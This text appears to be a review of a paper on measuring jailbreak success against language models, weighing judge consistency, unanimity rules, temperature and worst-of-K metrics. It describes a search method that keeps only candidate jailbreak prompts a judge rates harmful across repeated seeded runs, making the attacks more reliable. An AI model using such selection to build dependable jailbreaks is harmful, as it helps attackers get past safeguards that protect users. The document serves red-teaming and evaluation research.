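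Requiring unanimous verdicts from an inconsistent judge doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. If the judge recognizes a harmful reply 95% of the time, it will call that reply harmful ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. The stricter rule removes some false alarms but misses more harmful replies, and we can't tell which effect is larger without human labels.

The paper contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increases single-verdict success rates by up to 54 points. Its results say that the same change lowers success rates, with the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, at ten verdicts. The results are more believable because the unanimity rule should lower success rates when a judge becomes less consistent.

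The size of the experiment is unclear too. The results mention ten prompts, but the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000. With ten prompts and five runs of each, the 95% interval for PAIR's 80% would be about 67% to 89%.

The other half of the proposal comes closer to measuring consistency. While searching for jailbreaks, the software submits each candidate prompt several times with different random seeds and keeps it only if the judge rates every reply harmful. Raising the requirement from one reply to ten increased the final success rate, measured with ten verdicts, by 12 to 30 points. Prompts selected this way work more reliably, so they are also more dangerous to publish.

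A consistency score fits threats in which one failure ruins the attack. Suppose a fraud scheme needs an agent to comply with ten separate instructions, and one refusal alerts the victim. If each instruction independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole scheme succeeds about 35% of the time, and a worst-of-10 score of nearly 100% would greatly exaggerate the danger. A consistency score also suits an attacker who gets one chance at an important target and wants the most reliable prompt.

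Worst-of-K fits an attacker who can easily retry and recognize success, such as someone testing exploit code at home. If someone posts a jailbreak online and thousands of people each try it once, the single-sample success rate is a better measure than greedy decoding or worst-of-K, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes.

A low consistency score should reassure a developer only if retries are impossible. A prompt that works half the time has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on all of ten attempts, but a 99.9% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in those ten.
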